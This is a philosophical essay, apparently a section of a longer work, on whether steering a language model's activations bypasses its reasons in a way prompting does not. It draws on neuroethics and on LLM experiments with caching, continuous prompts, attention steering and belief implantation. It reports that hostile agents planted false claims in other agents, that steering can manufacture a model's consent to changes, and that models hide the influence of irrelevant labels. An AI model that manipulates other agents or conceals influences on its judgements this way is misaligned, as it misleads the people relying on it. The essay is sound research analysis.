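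The parity principle gives only limited support to step 5 of the argument from shared mechanism, which says that bypassing reasons can't mark steering as worse than prompting. The principle still allows steering to be worse if it has worse effects, including effects on the agent's control. If Bublitz and Merkel are right that direct interventions leave people with less control over their own minds, Levy can count that against the interventions, and would deny only that being direct is a further fault.

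Levy's view can accommodate the earlier comparison between good news about a biopsy and a drug that brings the same relief. A defender of parity can object to the drug because it would leave the patient relieved even after the hospital admitted to mixing up the samples. The remaining disagreement is over cases in which two influences have the same effects now and would still have them whatever changed later. Such cases may be rare outside thought experiments.

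People can reject parity without preferring external influences. In *Why Internal Moral Enhancement Might Be Politically Better than External Moral Enhancement*, Danaher compares altering how the brain processes moral information with using outside signals to push people towards good behaviour. He thinks the internal approach might be politically better.

### Green walls and calming sprays

Much of what reaches us through the senses gives us no reasons, which is the hardest problem for anyone who draws a line between acting on someone's brain and using words. Douglas illustrates this with three prison superintendents. One reduces violence by spraying a drug that weakens aggressive impulses. Another stops an epidemic by spraying a substance that makes infected prisoners less contagious but has no mental effects. The third reduces violence by painting the corridors a soothing green.

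| Case | Enters the body | Reduces aggression | Works through sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calming Spray | Yes | Yes | No |
| Antiviral Spray | Yes | No | No |
| Calming Walls | No | Yes | Yes |

All three superintendents announce what they are doing, none of the measures harms anyone's health, and each prevents a similar amount of harm. Douglas expects most people to find Calming Spray worse than Antiviral Spray. Both sprays enter the body, so the extra objection to Calming Spray must concern its effect on the mind. But Calming Walls affects the mind in the same way, and it seems harmless.

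Failing to engage the prisoners' rational capacities does not make Calming Spray worse than the green walls, because the walls do not engage them either. Douglas stipulates that the colour works by a brute unconscious process, so the prisoners do not treat green paint as a reason to be calm.

Another suggestion is that the superintendent has authority over the colour of the walls but not over the chemistry of the prisoners' brains. Douglas replies that if this is because prisoners own their bodies, the objection is to bodily interference. If the objection is to mental interference, we still need an explanation of why this kind is wrong, and that explanation would presumably apply no matter who interfered.

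The most promising difference is that the walls work through perception. Douglas considers two reasons why this might matter:

- **Transparency.** The prisoners can see the walls, but they can see the spray too. In neither case can they observe the process that calms them.
- **Resistance.** A prisoner could escape the walls by keeping his eyes shut, or the spray by wearing a gas mask. But once he looks at the walls, he can't choose not to see green, and he has no direct control over what the colour does to him.

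Douglas stipulates that Calming Spray and Calming Walls are equally hard to resist, and finds that the spray still seems worse. We could deny that the mental effects of Calming Spray are seriously objectionable, accept that those of Calming Walls are too, or insist on a moral difference that nobody can satisfactorily explain. Douglas thinks all three options have awkward implications and does not choose between them.

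Viktor Ivanković (2023) responds to this kind of challenge by arguing that differences in physical invasiveness, disclosure and avoidance, and inevitability may each be too weak to separate environmental influences from neurointerventions, but that together they can do it. Inevitability favours the green walls because walls have to be some colour, whereas nobody has to spray anything. It might also favour prompts, since a model needs some text to answer but does not need a steering vector.

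Some features of prompts resemble green paint. For example, the order of the examples in a prompt can change a model's answer without giving the model a reason to answer differently. If engineers do nothing wrong by choosing an order that works, then steering can't be wrong merely because it gives the model no reasons.

Other accounts distinguish influences by whether they engage a person's reasons, and accept that some influences through the senses do not. Douglas, in *Protecting Minds* (2026), defends a right against some actions that change a person's mental states through processes insensitive to the relevant reasons. The clearest violations are physical changes to someone's brain without consent, but Douglas also includes subliminal images and conditioning by computer games through loot boxes, which contain random rewards. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* defends a similar right to form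 attitudes in the light of reasons. If either right applied to language models, it could rule out some prompts and might allow some steering vectors.

### Nudges, fear and habit

Many everyday influences are hard to classify even by this standard. A post on the Uehiro Oxford Institute's blog describes two ways to get a woman to save more for retirement. One is to explain how compound interest would increase her savings. The other is to change the default on her pension form, because people tend to accept defaults. The second is a nudge, a change in how choices are presented that leaves all the options open. Critics say the explanation respects her reason and the nudge bypasses it.

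In 2019, Levy argued that nudges usually give reasons. People tend to read an option's default status or prominent position as an implicit recommendation, and following a recommendation is often rational. If he is right, even a prompt as simple as an order to use emojis could give a model a reason in this sense, because the order is some evidence that the user wants them.

In *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too* (2022), Douglas doubts that nudged people are responding to recommendations. He imagines a woman who treats every receipt she finds on the ground as a tip to visit the shop that issued it. Even when someone has dropped a receipt as a tip, she hasn't recognised the recommendation, because she would have taken any receipt as one. Similarly, in one study he cites, placing food where it was easy to notice worked equally well whether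 or not the researchers disclosed their motives. Only 3 of the 91 people correctly identified the nudge afterwards.

Levy could say instead that a nudge gives a reason if people respond to it only when they have that reason. But Douglas argues that a drug could pass this test. In his example, a prison cafeteria sprays a hormone that makes prisoners thirsty, and the hormone works better the more dehydrated they are. Their response then depends on how much reason they have to drink, yet it is doubtful that spraying them treats them as rational. So anyone who defends nudges this way must either find another difference between nudges and the drug or accept that some drugs give reasons. The same problem would arise for a steering vector that worked only when a model had good reason to do what the engineer wanted.

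Geoff Keeling objected that Levy's earlier defense of nudges did not show that they respect autonomy. In *Nudges to reason*, Levy (2018) replied that Keeling had shown at most that certain uses of nudges may threaten autonomy. Parmer, in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, examines the worry that being nudged undermines a person's ability to reason well. If it does, nudges would also affect the mechanism itself.

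Emotional appeals can also engage a person's reasons, bypass them, or do both. Fear of lung cancer can be a sensible response to the figures, and it will probably fade if the figures turn out to be wrong. Sad music in a charity advertisement may increase donations whether or not the charity does any good. A typical advertisement has both sad music and facts, and the donor may not know which moved her to give.

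A person can form a habit first and learn the reasons for it later. Parents make a small child say "thank you" long before she can understand why it matters. Robert Sparrow, whom Douglas quotes in his paper on the prisons, explains why we might still regard this as respectful. An educator must be able to justify what she teaches, and must be open to changing her mind if the learner has a good counterargument. Sparrow thinks this holds even when the learner cannot argue back. By contrast, he says, someone who reshapes people by biomedical means treats them as objects.

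Sparrow holds that the moral difference lies partly in the relationship between the two people, so it could remain even if the two influences had identical effects on the brain. This view doesn't clearly favour prompts over steering, though. An engineer who tries a thousand wordings and keeps whichever scores best is treating the model as an object to adjust, even if the winning prompt contains an argument.

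### Arguments also change neurons

The main reply to the argument from shared mechanism is that the same reasoning leads to implausible conclusions about people. A doctor's explanation and her electrode both change how a patient's neurons fire, but few people conclude that explaining is a form of brain stimulation. Douglas makes a similar point in his paper on nudges, using the example of cafeteria staff who tell prisoners that spinach contains a lot of vitamins. The staff rely on sound making the prisoners' eardrums vibrate, but they surely treat the prisoners as rational.

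Two things can be the same at one level of description and different at another. For a healthy patient, the mercury stands at the same height in a working thermometer and in one stuck at 37 degrees. Only the working thermometer would show a fever, but no measurement of the mercury while the patient is healthy could reveal this difference.

On Fischer and Ravizza's account, responding to reasons also depends on what would happen in other circumstances. A steering vector and an argument might shift a model's activations identically at one moment, but only the argument's effect would disappear if the model learned that the argument's premises were false. Heyman and Vandeputte trained steering to imitate prompts, but even a much closer match than they achieved would therefore not establish step 4, that prompting and steering do not differ in kind.

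A defender of the argument can answer that this reply relies on knowledge we have about people but not about models. People could tell persuading from drugging long before anyone knew about neurons. They ask each other for reasons, object to bad ones and remember changing their minds. This gives us good grounds to keep the distinction even after we learn that both change neurons. With language models, engineers understood the basic computations first, and whether any of them amount to reasoning is the point in dispute. So we can't assume that models have a higher-level difference just because people do.

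This counter-reply is correct about what the human case can prove. But the moral claim about steering applies only to models that can respond to reasons, if there are any. Such a model would have to treat a good reason differently from noise, and that difference would exist at a higher level than its activations. If no model can respond to reasons, steering doesn't bypass reasons and prompting doesn't engage them. The counter-reply therefore casts doubt on whether the moral question arises, but it doesn't show that prompts and vectors are alike if it does.

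To show that, the defender would need evidence that vectors can act, as arguments do, on a model's capacity to respond to reasons. Some vectors might do this, but the fact that prompts and vectors both change activations isn't enough to establish it.

We also understand human reasoning less well than the counter-reply suggests. Philosophers who study nudges still disagree about whether a pension default gives a reason, and people often invent explanations for their own choices. Fischer and Ravizza's test concerns what a mechanism would do, so researchers could in principle apply it to a model without first deciding whether the model is conscious. A sceptic will object that a model might pass by imitating text from people who respond to reasons. At some point, an imitation that adjusted correctly to every change in the reasons would be hard to distinguish from actually responding to them,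 but Fischer and Ravizza wrote about people and did not have to say where that point is.

Bradley and Saad's argument about Emma, the emulated human, avoids this difficulty by stipulating that she has a human mind. Anyone who extends their objection about short-circuiting normal belief-forming processes to language models has to say which of a model's processes are normal. Training produced all of those processes without offering the model reasons, but that doesn't by itself show that none of them has special standing, or that there is nothing to bypass. Genes and early upbringing also shape people without offering them reasons, and adults still have a capacity for reasoning that others can bypass.

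### Objections that don't depend on bypassing

Even if nobody can draw a principled line between engaging and bypassing reasons, steering may still be wrong on other grounds. According to Aas's *In defence of mental integrity*, Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel similarly argue that people may not need a special right to mental integrity, because more familiar rights and wrongs already cover the same cases. Aas defends the right against this challenge.

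The objection that an intervention causes lasting harm is the easiest to sustain, and it is fully compatible with the parity principle. For a language model, this objection depends on whether anything can be good or bad for the model, which is a separate question from whether the model can respond to reasons. The objection may also apply less often to steering than to retraining, because an engineer can switch steering off and the stored weights stay the same.

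The objection to secrecy also still applies. Douglas describes a barista who puts a hunger-suppressing drug in a dieting customer's drinks. If the customer does not know, the barista has wronged her partly by hiding it. The same complaint could apply to hidden instructions in a prompt if they deceive someone, but a model can at least read them.

A weaker form of the objection about control remains. Without a line between engaging and bypassing reasons, a critic can no longer say that steering takes control away *because* it bypasses reasons. She can still ask how easily a model can resist an influence or recover from it, and whether anyone else can stop it. These are differences of degree, and a forceful prompt could do worse than a weak steering vector. It also matters who can intervene, since a company that can edit a model's activations at will has great power over the model even if it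 never uses it.

The consent requirement is the hardest to keep. We usually need someone's permission to put an electrode in their brain but not to offer them an argument. The natural explanation is that they can weigh the argument and reject it. If that explanation fails, we need another reason to require consent for steering but not for prompting. Douglas and Forsberg note that bodily integrity often serves as the reason in medicine, but a language model has no obvious equivalent of a body that would be invaded by steering but not by prompting. A critic could require consent for both, but that would make it hard to talk to a model at all. Alternatively, the critic could require consent only for large or harmful changes, however they are made.

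Even where consent is required, a model's "yes" may do little to justify changing it. Panickssery and colleagues found that steering can make a model more likely to consent to being changed. An engineer who steers a model this way and then asks its permission has influenced the answer that was supposed to justify the steering. A prompt can cause the same problem, as when a user tells the model to agree to everything and then asks whether it agrees.

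## Tests for telling reason-giving from bypassing in language models

A critic who says that steering bypasses a model's reasons needs a way to tell when an influence gives the model a reason and when it only pushes. She could ask any of six questions:

- Did the influence enter as text or as an edit to the activations?
- Could some prompt have produced the same internal state?
- Does the influence act as evidence or as a change in the model's prior?
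- Do later layers use it according to its meaning?
- Does its effect disappear when someone withdraws whatever supported it?
- Can the model detect it and endorse it?

A useful question has a clear, measurable and morally relevant answer. The question about withdrawing support comes closest, although nobody seems to have tested both prompts and steering vectors this way in the same experiment.

### Text or edited activations

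An engineer can usually check what she did to see whether an influence entered as text. But a common way of saving computing time shows that this distinction can't be what matters morally.

Later tokens can draw on a prompt only through the keys and values that each layer computes for the prompt's tokens. Many chatbots put the same long instructions before every conversation. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) explains that requests beginning with the same tokens produce identical keys and values for those tokens. With prefix caching, the software computes them once, stores them and loads them for the next user. Some systems, such as those in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026), keep them in a shared store so that a different copy of the model can load them.

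Copying numbers into a model's memory is not enough to bypass its reasons. Suppose a model processes a doctor's argument against smoking on Monday, followed by a patient's question. On Tuesday another patient asks the same question, and the software loads Monday's keys and values for the argument instead of having the model process it again. In exact arithmetic, the model computes the same numbers for the question on both days. It can still quote the argument, look for a flaw in it, or change its answer if the patient reports that the figures were wrong. If copying were enough to bypass the model's reasons, the same argument would have engaged them on Monday and bypassed them on Tuesday.

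In practice, responses with and without caching may not match exactly. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that turning on the cache in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, changed the generated text for 30% to 52% of prompts. Two documentation pages, Anthropic's *Prompt Caching (beta)* and vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, state that caching does not change responses. Rounding is a plausible cause of the differences, because a tiny numerical change can alter which token is chosen, and the rest of the answer then builds on that token. Few people would take such differences as evidence that the model had stopped reading its instructions.

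The critic could reply that the stored numbers are acceptable because they came from text. She would then be relying on where the numbers came from instead of how they entered the model, but where a steering vector came from makes no difference to what the model computes.

Prefix caching works because it restores every token at every layer. Much smaller transfers do not have the same effect. Li and colleagues took a record of 64 coin tosses and copied the activations of its last one or four tokens, at a band of middle layers, into a record of 8 tosses. In Qwen3.8 27B, the short record was still worth only about 2 tosses of evidence, compared with 21 for the long one. Prefix caching therefore shows that editing a model's internal numbers can deliver an argument, but it gives no reason to think that a typical steering vector does.

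### States that a prompt could produce

The second question has a clear answer if the state must exactly match one that a prompt produces, but adding a trace of random noise is enough to make a state fail that test. The critic could instead ask whether the state is *close* to such a match, but research on continuous prompts suggests that closeness can be badly misleading.

A continuous prompt consists of lists of numbers that take the place of the tokens' embeddings. An optimisation procedure chooses these lists, and they need not match any word. The prompt enters where text would, before the first layer, but nobody can read it. To interpret one, researchers often find the word whose embedding is nearest to each list.

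Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the nearest words may have nothing to do with what the prompt makes the model do. They searched for continuous prompts that minimised

task error + *γ* × distance from a chosen text

where *γ* sets how much the second term counts. They used GPT-2 Large, five classification tasks and 62 texts, which were either instructions for other tasks or random sentences. One task was to decide whether a film review was positive or negative. On this task the model's accuracy averaged 91.9%, compared with 92.4% when the search ignored the chosen text, and the nearest words overlapped almost completely with that text. A prompt that made the model classify reviews correctly could therefore read as an instruction to do something else, even to reverse the sentiment.

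This is possible because many lists of numbers can have the same nearest word, just as many houses can have the same nearest town. GPT-2 Large is old and small, but Khashabi and colleagues found that the mismatch grew with larger models and longer prompts. So even if a steered state is closest to the state produced by a certain argument, researchers can't assume that the model is responding to that argument.

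Researchers also cannot try every prompt. They can show that a state is reachable by finding a prompt that produces it, but failing to find one proves little. Reachability is also the wrong moral test, because by that standard a nonsense string that extracts a password would be acceptable.

### Evidence or a change in the prior

Researchers can use Bigelow and colleagues' equation, in which examples add evidence and steering shifts the prior, to turn the third question into something they can measure. The distinction between adding evidence and shifting the prior also has some moral relevance, because evidence works through its content. But examples in a prompt don't always work through their content.

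Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave 12 models examples of tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text, usually 16 at a time, then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, although random labels should have made the examples nearly useless if the models had been learning which label went with which text. Even when every label was wrong, some models kept over 90% of the benefit of having examples.

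Other features of the examples mattered more. Replacing the texts with unrelated sentences lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label from the text. Min and colleagues conclude that the examples mainly indicated the kind of input text, the available labels and the format of the answer.

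A later paper, *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), made the labels consistently wrong and tested whether models would adopt the reversed meanings. The largest models did, small ones kept to the usual meanings, and GPT-3's accuracy fell only to the level of guessing. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) found that training models to follow instructions made them worse at following reversed labels, and that training them on arbitrary labels restored the ability on some datasets.

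Evidence is mixed on whether small models can learn reversed label meanings from examples. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that they cannot, but *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with just over a billion parameters improved with reversed examples. These results may not conflict, since improving is easier than fully adopting the new meanings.

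It is hard to say which response to wrong labels is more reasonable. A person who saw "a dull, lifeless film" labeled "positive" might decide that the labels were reversed, or that whoever wrote them had made a mistake. If she decided they were a mistake, she would ignore them *because* she was responding to reasons.

Models sometimes weigh text by the strength of the evidence it offers. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found that models followed false claims more often when the source was more credible. The official result of a lookup tool was especially influential, but most models responded nearly as much when a user reported what the tool had returned. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), models read up to 16 pieces of evidence for or against a hypothesis. On average, the evidence multiplied the odds that Qwen3 gave to the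 truth by about 2.7, and Claude Opus 5's odds by about 1.4.

By contrast, a persona instruction acts mostly as a prior, like steering at every token. Yet most people would not consider that a reason to object to the instruction.

### Use according to meaning

Shih and colleagues propose that an edit changes what a model computes from only if a later step uses the edited value according to its meaning. Their puzzle edit met this standard because the model used the edited phase to choose its next move, but they could not show that function vectors met it. The standard is clear when researchers know the rule that the next step should follow, which they rarely do outside puzzles. For example, no rule specifies exactly how much less often a model should use emojis after learning that the reader is a judge.

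Attention steering makes the question harder, because it adds no content. It makes the model pay more attention to words already in the prompt. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, do this by changing the keys of the chosen words:

*k′* = *k* + *gPk*

Here *k* is a word's key, *P* is a matrix that picks out the part of the key associated with relevance, and *g* sets the strength. *P* comes from comparing the keys of the same words in prompts containing a relevant question and prompts containing an irrelevant one.

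Suppose a key is (2, 1), *P* keeps the first number and sets the second to 0, and *g* is 0.5. The new key is (2, 1) + 0.5 × (2, 0) = (3, 1). For a query of (1, 1), the score rises from 3 to 4, which multiplies the word's unnormalized attention weight by *e*, or about 2.7. The word's value, the information it contributes to later tokens, stays the same at that step.

Li, Niu and colleagues tested the method on prompts containing an old fact, then a new fact that replaces it, then a question. Without steering, Qwen3 4B favoured the new fact in 45% of cases. Putting asterisks around the new fact raised this to 58%, and steering attention towards the new fact raised it to 99%. Steering with random directions instead of *P* still gave 95%, so in this test the extra emphasis seems to have mattered more than the learned directions.

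The model presumably uses the highlighted words according to their meaning, since they are ordinary text, but it doesn't control how much attention they get. A clerk might similarly highlight all the prosecution's documents for a judge and none of the defence's. The judge can still understand what she reads and disagree with it, but the clerk has influenced her verdict without giving her another reason.

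Responding to a reason seems to require using content according to its meaning, but the case of the accountant with the secretly altered memory shows that this isn't enough.

### Withdrawing the support for a choice

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways in which new information can defeat a reason. *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR*, which describes the reasoning program he designed, illustrates them with an object that looks red. Its appearance is a reason to believe that it is red. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe that the object is not red. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the object's appearance indicates its colour. For example, if red lights are shining on the object, its looking red is little evidence that it is red, but we have no new reason to think that it is some other colour.

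We can test whether an influence works through a reason by undercutting that reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a couple ask a model whether to move their wedding indoors, and the model gives "indoors" a probability of 0.3. Adding a forecast of rain to the prompt raises the probability to 0.8. Then we add an announcement from the weather service that it published last year's forecast by mistake and has withdrawn it, and the probability falls to 0.35. The forecast raised the probability by 0.5, and the announcement reversed 0.45 of that, or 90%.

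Now suppose an engineer leaves out the forecast and uses a steering vector that also raises the probability to 0.8. The model reads the same announcement, and the probability stays at 0.8. The news has undone none of the vector's effect. In general,

share undone = 1 − (effect remaining after the news / effect before the news)

where researchers measure each effect against a model that has neither the forecast nor the vector. The comparison after the news needs a model that also reads the announcement, because mentioning the weather might change the answer by itself.

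General counter-evidence makes a weaker test. Suppose the couple report a barometer reading that suggests dry weather instead of the announcement. If effects add up in log odds, as in Bigelow and colleagues' equation, this report might subtract 2 from the log odds regardless of what else the model has read.

| | At first | After the announcement | After the barometer reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither forecast nor vector | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
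| Forecast in the prompt | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Steering vector | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.35 |

The barometer reading lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.35 both in the steered model and in the model that read the forecast. That fall alone doesn't show that the steered model reconsidered, because the reading also lowers the probability from 0.30 to 0.05 when there is neither a forecast nor a vector. The forecast and the vector each still add about 2.2 to the log odds, so the reading has counteracted their effects without removing them.

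A model may also give too much weight to counter-evidence. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model changed its confidence more after opposing advice than an ideal Bayesian observer would. A model that changes its answer could therefore be deferring to the latest message rather than responding to its content.

A second forecast, predicting dry weather, would also be a poor choice. *Intuitions and the modelling of defeasible reasoning* discusses two witnesses, one who says the suspect stabbed the victim and one who says he shot the victim. Each contradicts the other and makes the other less credible. In the same way, the second forecast would rebut the first and partly undercut it, so researchers could not tell which effect they were measuring. The weather service's announcement avoids this problem because it gives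 no information about whether it will rain.

### Making the test fair

A steered model might ignore the announcement that the forecast has been withdrawn simply because the announcement has nothing to do with the vector. The engineer should therefore build the vector from prompts with and without the forecast. If adding this vector gives the model the idea that forecasters expect rain, the announcement should undo its effect, and the vector could pass the test. If the vector only makes the word "indoors" more likely, the announcement should make no difference.

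Timing also matters, because an engineer who adds the vector at every token is still adding it while the model reads the announcement and writes its answer. For a fair comparison, she should also try adding it only once, where the forecast would have been. In two of Li and colleagues' models, new coin tosses undid most of the effect of such single edits, but those tosses were counter-evidence, and a model might respond quite differently to an announcement.

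Researchers also have to tell the model that the forecast has been withdrawn, not just delete it from the prompt. Deleting a nonsense string removes its effect, and so does switching off a steering vector, though neither the string nor the vector gave the model a reason. Announcing the withdrawal tests whether the model connects it with something it had already accepted.

Finally, the forecast should be the model's only support for the choice, because an agent that keeps a belief after losing one of several supports may still be reasoning well. In a scheduling task from *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), for example, hostile agents falsely claimed that a participant was travelling all week. The researchers took 220 cases in which other agents had accepted the claim and asked those agents again. Given the whole conversation, they gave the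 false answer 58% of the time. Deleting the single message that seemed most necessary lowered this only to 50%, but deleting a larger set of messages that supported the claim lowered it to 2%.

### How models treat corrected and doubtful claims

No published experiment seems to compare a prompt with a steering vector by withdrawing a reason in this way. Text benchmarks test parts of the idea. Belief-R, for example, tests whether models retract conclusions when they should and otherwise keep them, according to *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating* (2026).

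Text would probably not get a perfect score. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) tested prompts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In eight of nine models, the odds of "Thursday" over "Monday" were about 2 to 10 times higher than with a prompt in which Thursday was the day of a dinner. The correction had not fully removed the effect of the original statement, though this doesn't mean that the models usually answered "Thursday".

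Telling a model to ignore something can also fail. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes research in which language models graded work after seeing earlier scores. Their grades moved toward those scores, even when the models were told to disregard them. The review also reports that models often ignore a wrong reference answer, so the result depends on the task and the form of the information.

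One of Li and colleagues' coin experiments came closer to testing undercutting. They told models that a source had given a certain probability of heads, and that the source had been right in either 95% or 55% of earlier cases. Qwen3 32B gave the unreliable source's claim less weight from the start. After 16 new tosses, it kept 83% of the effect of the reliable source's claim but only 45% of the effect of the unreliable one's. Llama 3.1 8B did neither, and Qwen3.8 27B kept about 30% of the effect for both sources. Li and colleagues gave the source's record at the start, so they didn't test what happens when a reason is withdrawn partway through, but Qwen3 32B clearly could use information about how far to trust a claim.

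In another test, Li and colleagues stopped the later part of a prompt from attending to the first 48 of 64 recorded tosses. In Llama 3.1 8B, this left 34% of the record's effect on the prediction and 29% of its weight as evidence. Blocking attention in this way amounts to deleting the tosses, but the result suggests why a prompt might do better than a steering vector on the withdrawal test. The model can reread a prompted forecast together with the announcement, but a steering edit may leave it no forecast to reread.

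Steering can also change how readily a model retracts what it has said. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) steered models towards believing or disbelieving answers they had just given. Models steered towards belief more often stopped straight after the answer, which left them no chance to correct it, while those steered towards disbelief tended to keep writing and were more likely to retract it. A similar vector could make a model fail to respond to other people's announcements, which would interfere with it more seriously than pushing it towards one choice.

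### Detecting and endorsing an influence

The last question fits a common intuition that an influence is more respectful if its target can notice and approve of it. But models report steering only some of the time, and they also overlook influences in text. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), language models compared pairs of answers that carried irrelevant labels. On one dataset, swapping which answer was labelled 2025 and which 1950 shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 30 percentage points in favour of the newer label, and Gemini's by 16. The models did not acknowledge the labels' influence. The labels were visible in the text, so a model may fail to report an influence even when it can reread it.

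Whether a person endorses a change in himself matters morally, but it doesn't show whether the change came from giving him reasons or from bypassing his reasoning. A smoker may be glad that a doctor used an electrode to remove his craving, although the electrode gave him no reason to stop. Another smoker may resent hearing the figures on lung cancer, but they are still reasons to stop.

A model's approval of an influence, like its consent to being changed, means little if that influence produced it. An engineer could reduce this problem by asking for approval before steering the model or after switching the vector off. If the model's answers express real attitudes, they would then be some evidence of whether it accepts the change, but not of whether the vector worked by giving it a reason.

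### Seven influences compared

The table applies the six questions to seven influences. "Prompt-imitating steering" is Heyman and Vandeputte's method, which trains an edit to reproduce the activations that an instruction causes. Several entries are judgements based on indirect evidence, and most entries on withdrawal mark gaps in the research.

| Influence | Enters as text? | Could a prompt produce the state? | Acts as evidence? | Used by its meaning? | Undone by withdrawal? | Can the model report it? |
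|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model follows it | Yes, if the model follows it | Probably in large part | Usually, by rereading |
| Examples with wrong labels | Yes | Yes | More so in large models | Varies | Untested | Partly, by rereading |
| Persona instruction | Yes | Yes | Mostly acts as a prior | Probably | Untested | Usually, by rereading |
| Learned continuous prompt | No | Not exactly | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
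| Difference-in-means vector | No | Almost surely not | Acts as a prior if added throughout | Depends on the vector | Untested | Sometimes |
| Prompt-imitating steering | No | Nearly, in some cases | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Attention steering | The words do, the emphasis doesn't | Unknown | Strengthens evidence already there | Yes, for the words | Untested | The words, but perhaps not the emphasis |

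Testing whether an influence enters as text separates prompts from edits almost perfectly, but prefix caching shows that this difference has little moral importance. The more important tests separate some prompts from others, and a persona instruction may have more in common with a steering vector than with a sound argument.

### A difference of degree that cuts across both methods

This pattern is the best evidence for treating the difference between reason-giving and bypassing as one of degree. A withdrawal can remove none, some or all of an effect, whether the effect came from text or steering. A correction removes only part of an earlier statement's influence. In Li and colleagues' experiments, models sometimes held to an instructed probability whatever the evidence, but gave up some steered beliefs after 16 tosses.

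In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how firmly models hold new beliefs. They tested whether models applied an implanted fact in related contexts, kept to it when challenged, and represented it internally like facts they already knew. Simple prompting and direct edits to the model's internals both failed to implant facts deeply, so these tests also did not separate the two methods. Further training on documents written to support a fact did better, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge of the world.

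The same words can also affect models differently. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) gave models suggestions that were sometimes right and sometimes wrong. SmolLM3 3B behaved as if every suggestion were fully credible, GPT-4o mini resisted even correct ones, and Qwen3 4B came closer to accepting only the correct ones. So whether a suggestion engages reasons depends partly on which model receives it.

On this view, a critic could object to any influence that would continue unchanged after its support was gone, which would include many steering vectors and some prompts. The objection would not apply to a vector whose effect disappeared when the model learned that the forecast was a mistake.

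A high score is not always better, however. Suppose an anonymous guest says that the forecast was withdrawn, but the weather service's website still shows it. A model that immediately drops the forecast is gullible. Researchers would need to vary how credible the announcement is and check that the model responds more to credible announcements than to doubtful ones. They would also have to decide how large a difference is enough, which might depend on how much harm the influence could do.

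### The case that no line holds

A sceptic can argue that the withdrawal test doesn't identify reason-giving. Suppose an engineer connects the wedding vector to a small classifier that reads the conversation and switches the vector off when a message withdraws the forecast. The withdrawal now undoes 100% of the vector's effect, compared with 90% of the effect of the forecast itself. Either the engineer has turned bypassing into reason-giving by adding a switch, or passing the test doesn't show that an influence engages the model's reasons.

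The critic will answer that the classifier, not the model, responded to the announcement. The engineer could meet this objection by putting the switch inside the model. Heyman and Vandeputte's method already sets the strength of its edit based on the activation it is about to change. An engineer could train a similar rule to reduce the strength to zero when the activations show that the model has read about the withdrawal. The model's processing of the news would then control the vector, much as attention controls how strongly a forecast in the prompt affects the answer. Unlike the attention mechanism, the switch would come from an engineer rather than from the model's original training, but it is hard to see why that should decide whether the model is responding to a reason.

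The sceptic can then argue that we have no test showing that prompting engages reasons and steering bypasses them. If responding to reasons is just changing in the right way when the reasons change, steering can do it. If it requires something more, none of these tests can detect that extra element, in prompts or in steering.

This is a strong argument against distinguishing the two methods, but a much weaker one against distinguishing particular influences. If the forecast turned out to be a mistake, a vector that switches off when the couple learn this would lead to different advice from one that stays on whatever they learn. A sceptic who denies that this difference matters would also have to deny that it matters whether a juror would change his mind on learning that the evidence was forged.

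The switch also covers only the cases the engineer prepared it for. The couple might discover that the forecast was for another town with the same name, that it gave the wrong year, or that the friend who passed it on was joking. A model that has read the forecast could respond to each of these discoveries without having been trained on that particular mistake. A serious version of the test would therefore mix many kinds of undercutting news the engineer had not anticipated with news that should make no difference. If a steering method did as well on that test as an ordinary forecast, a critic would find it very hard to say which of the model's reasons the method had bypassed.
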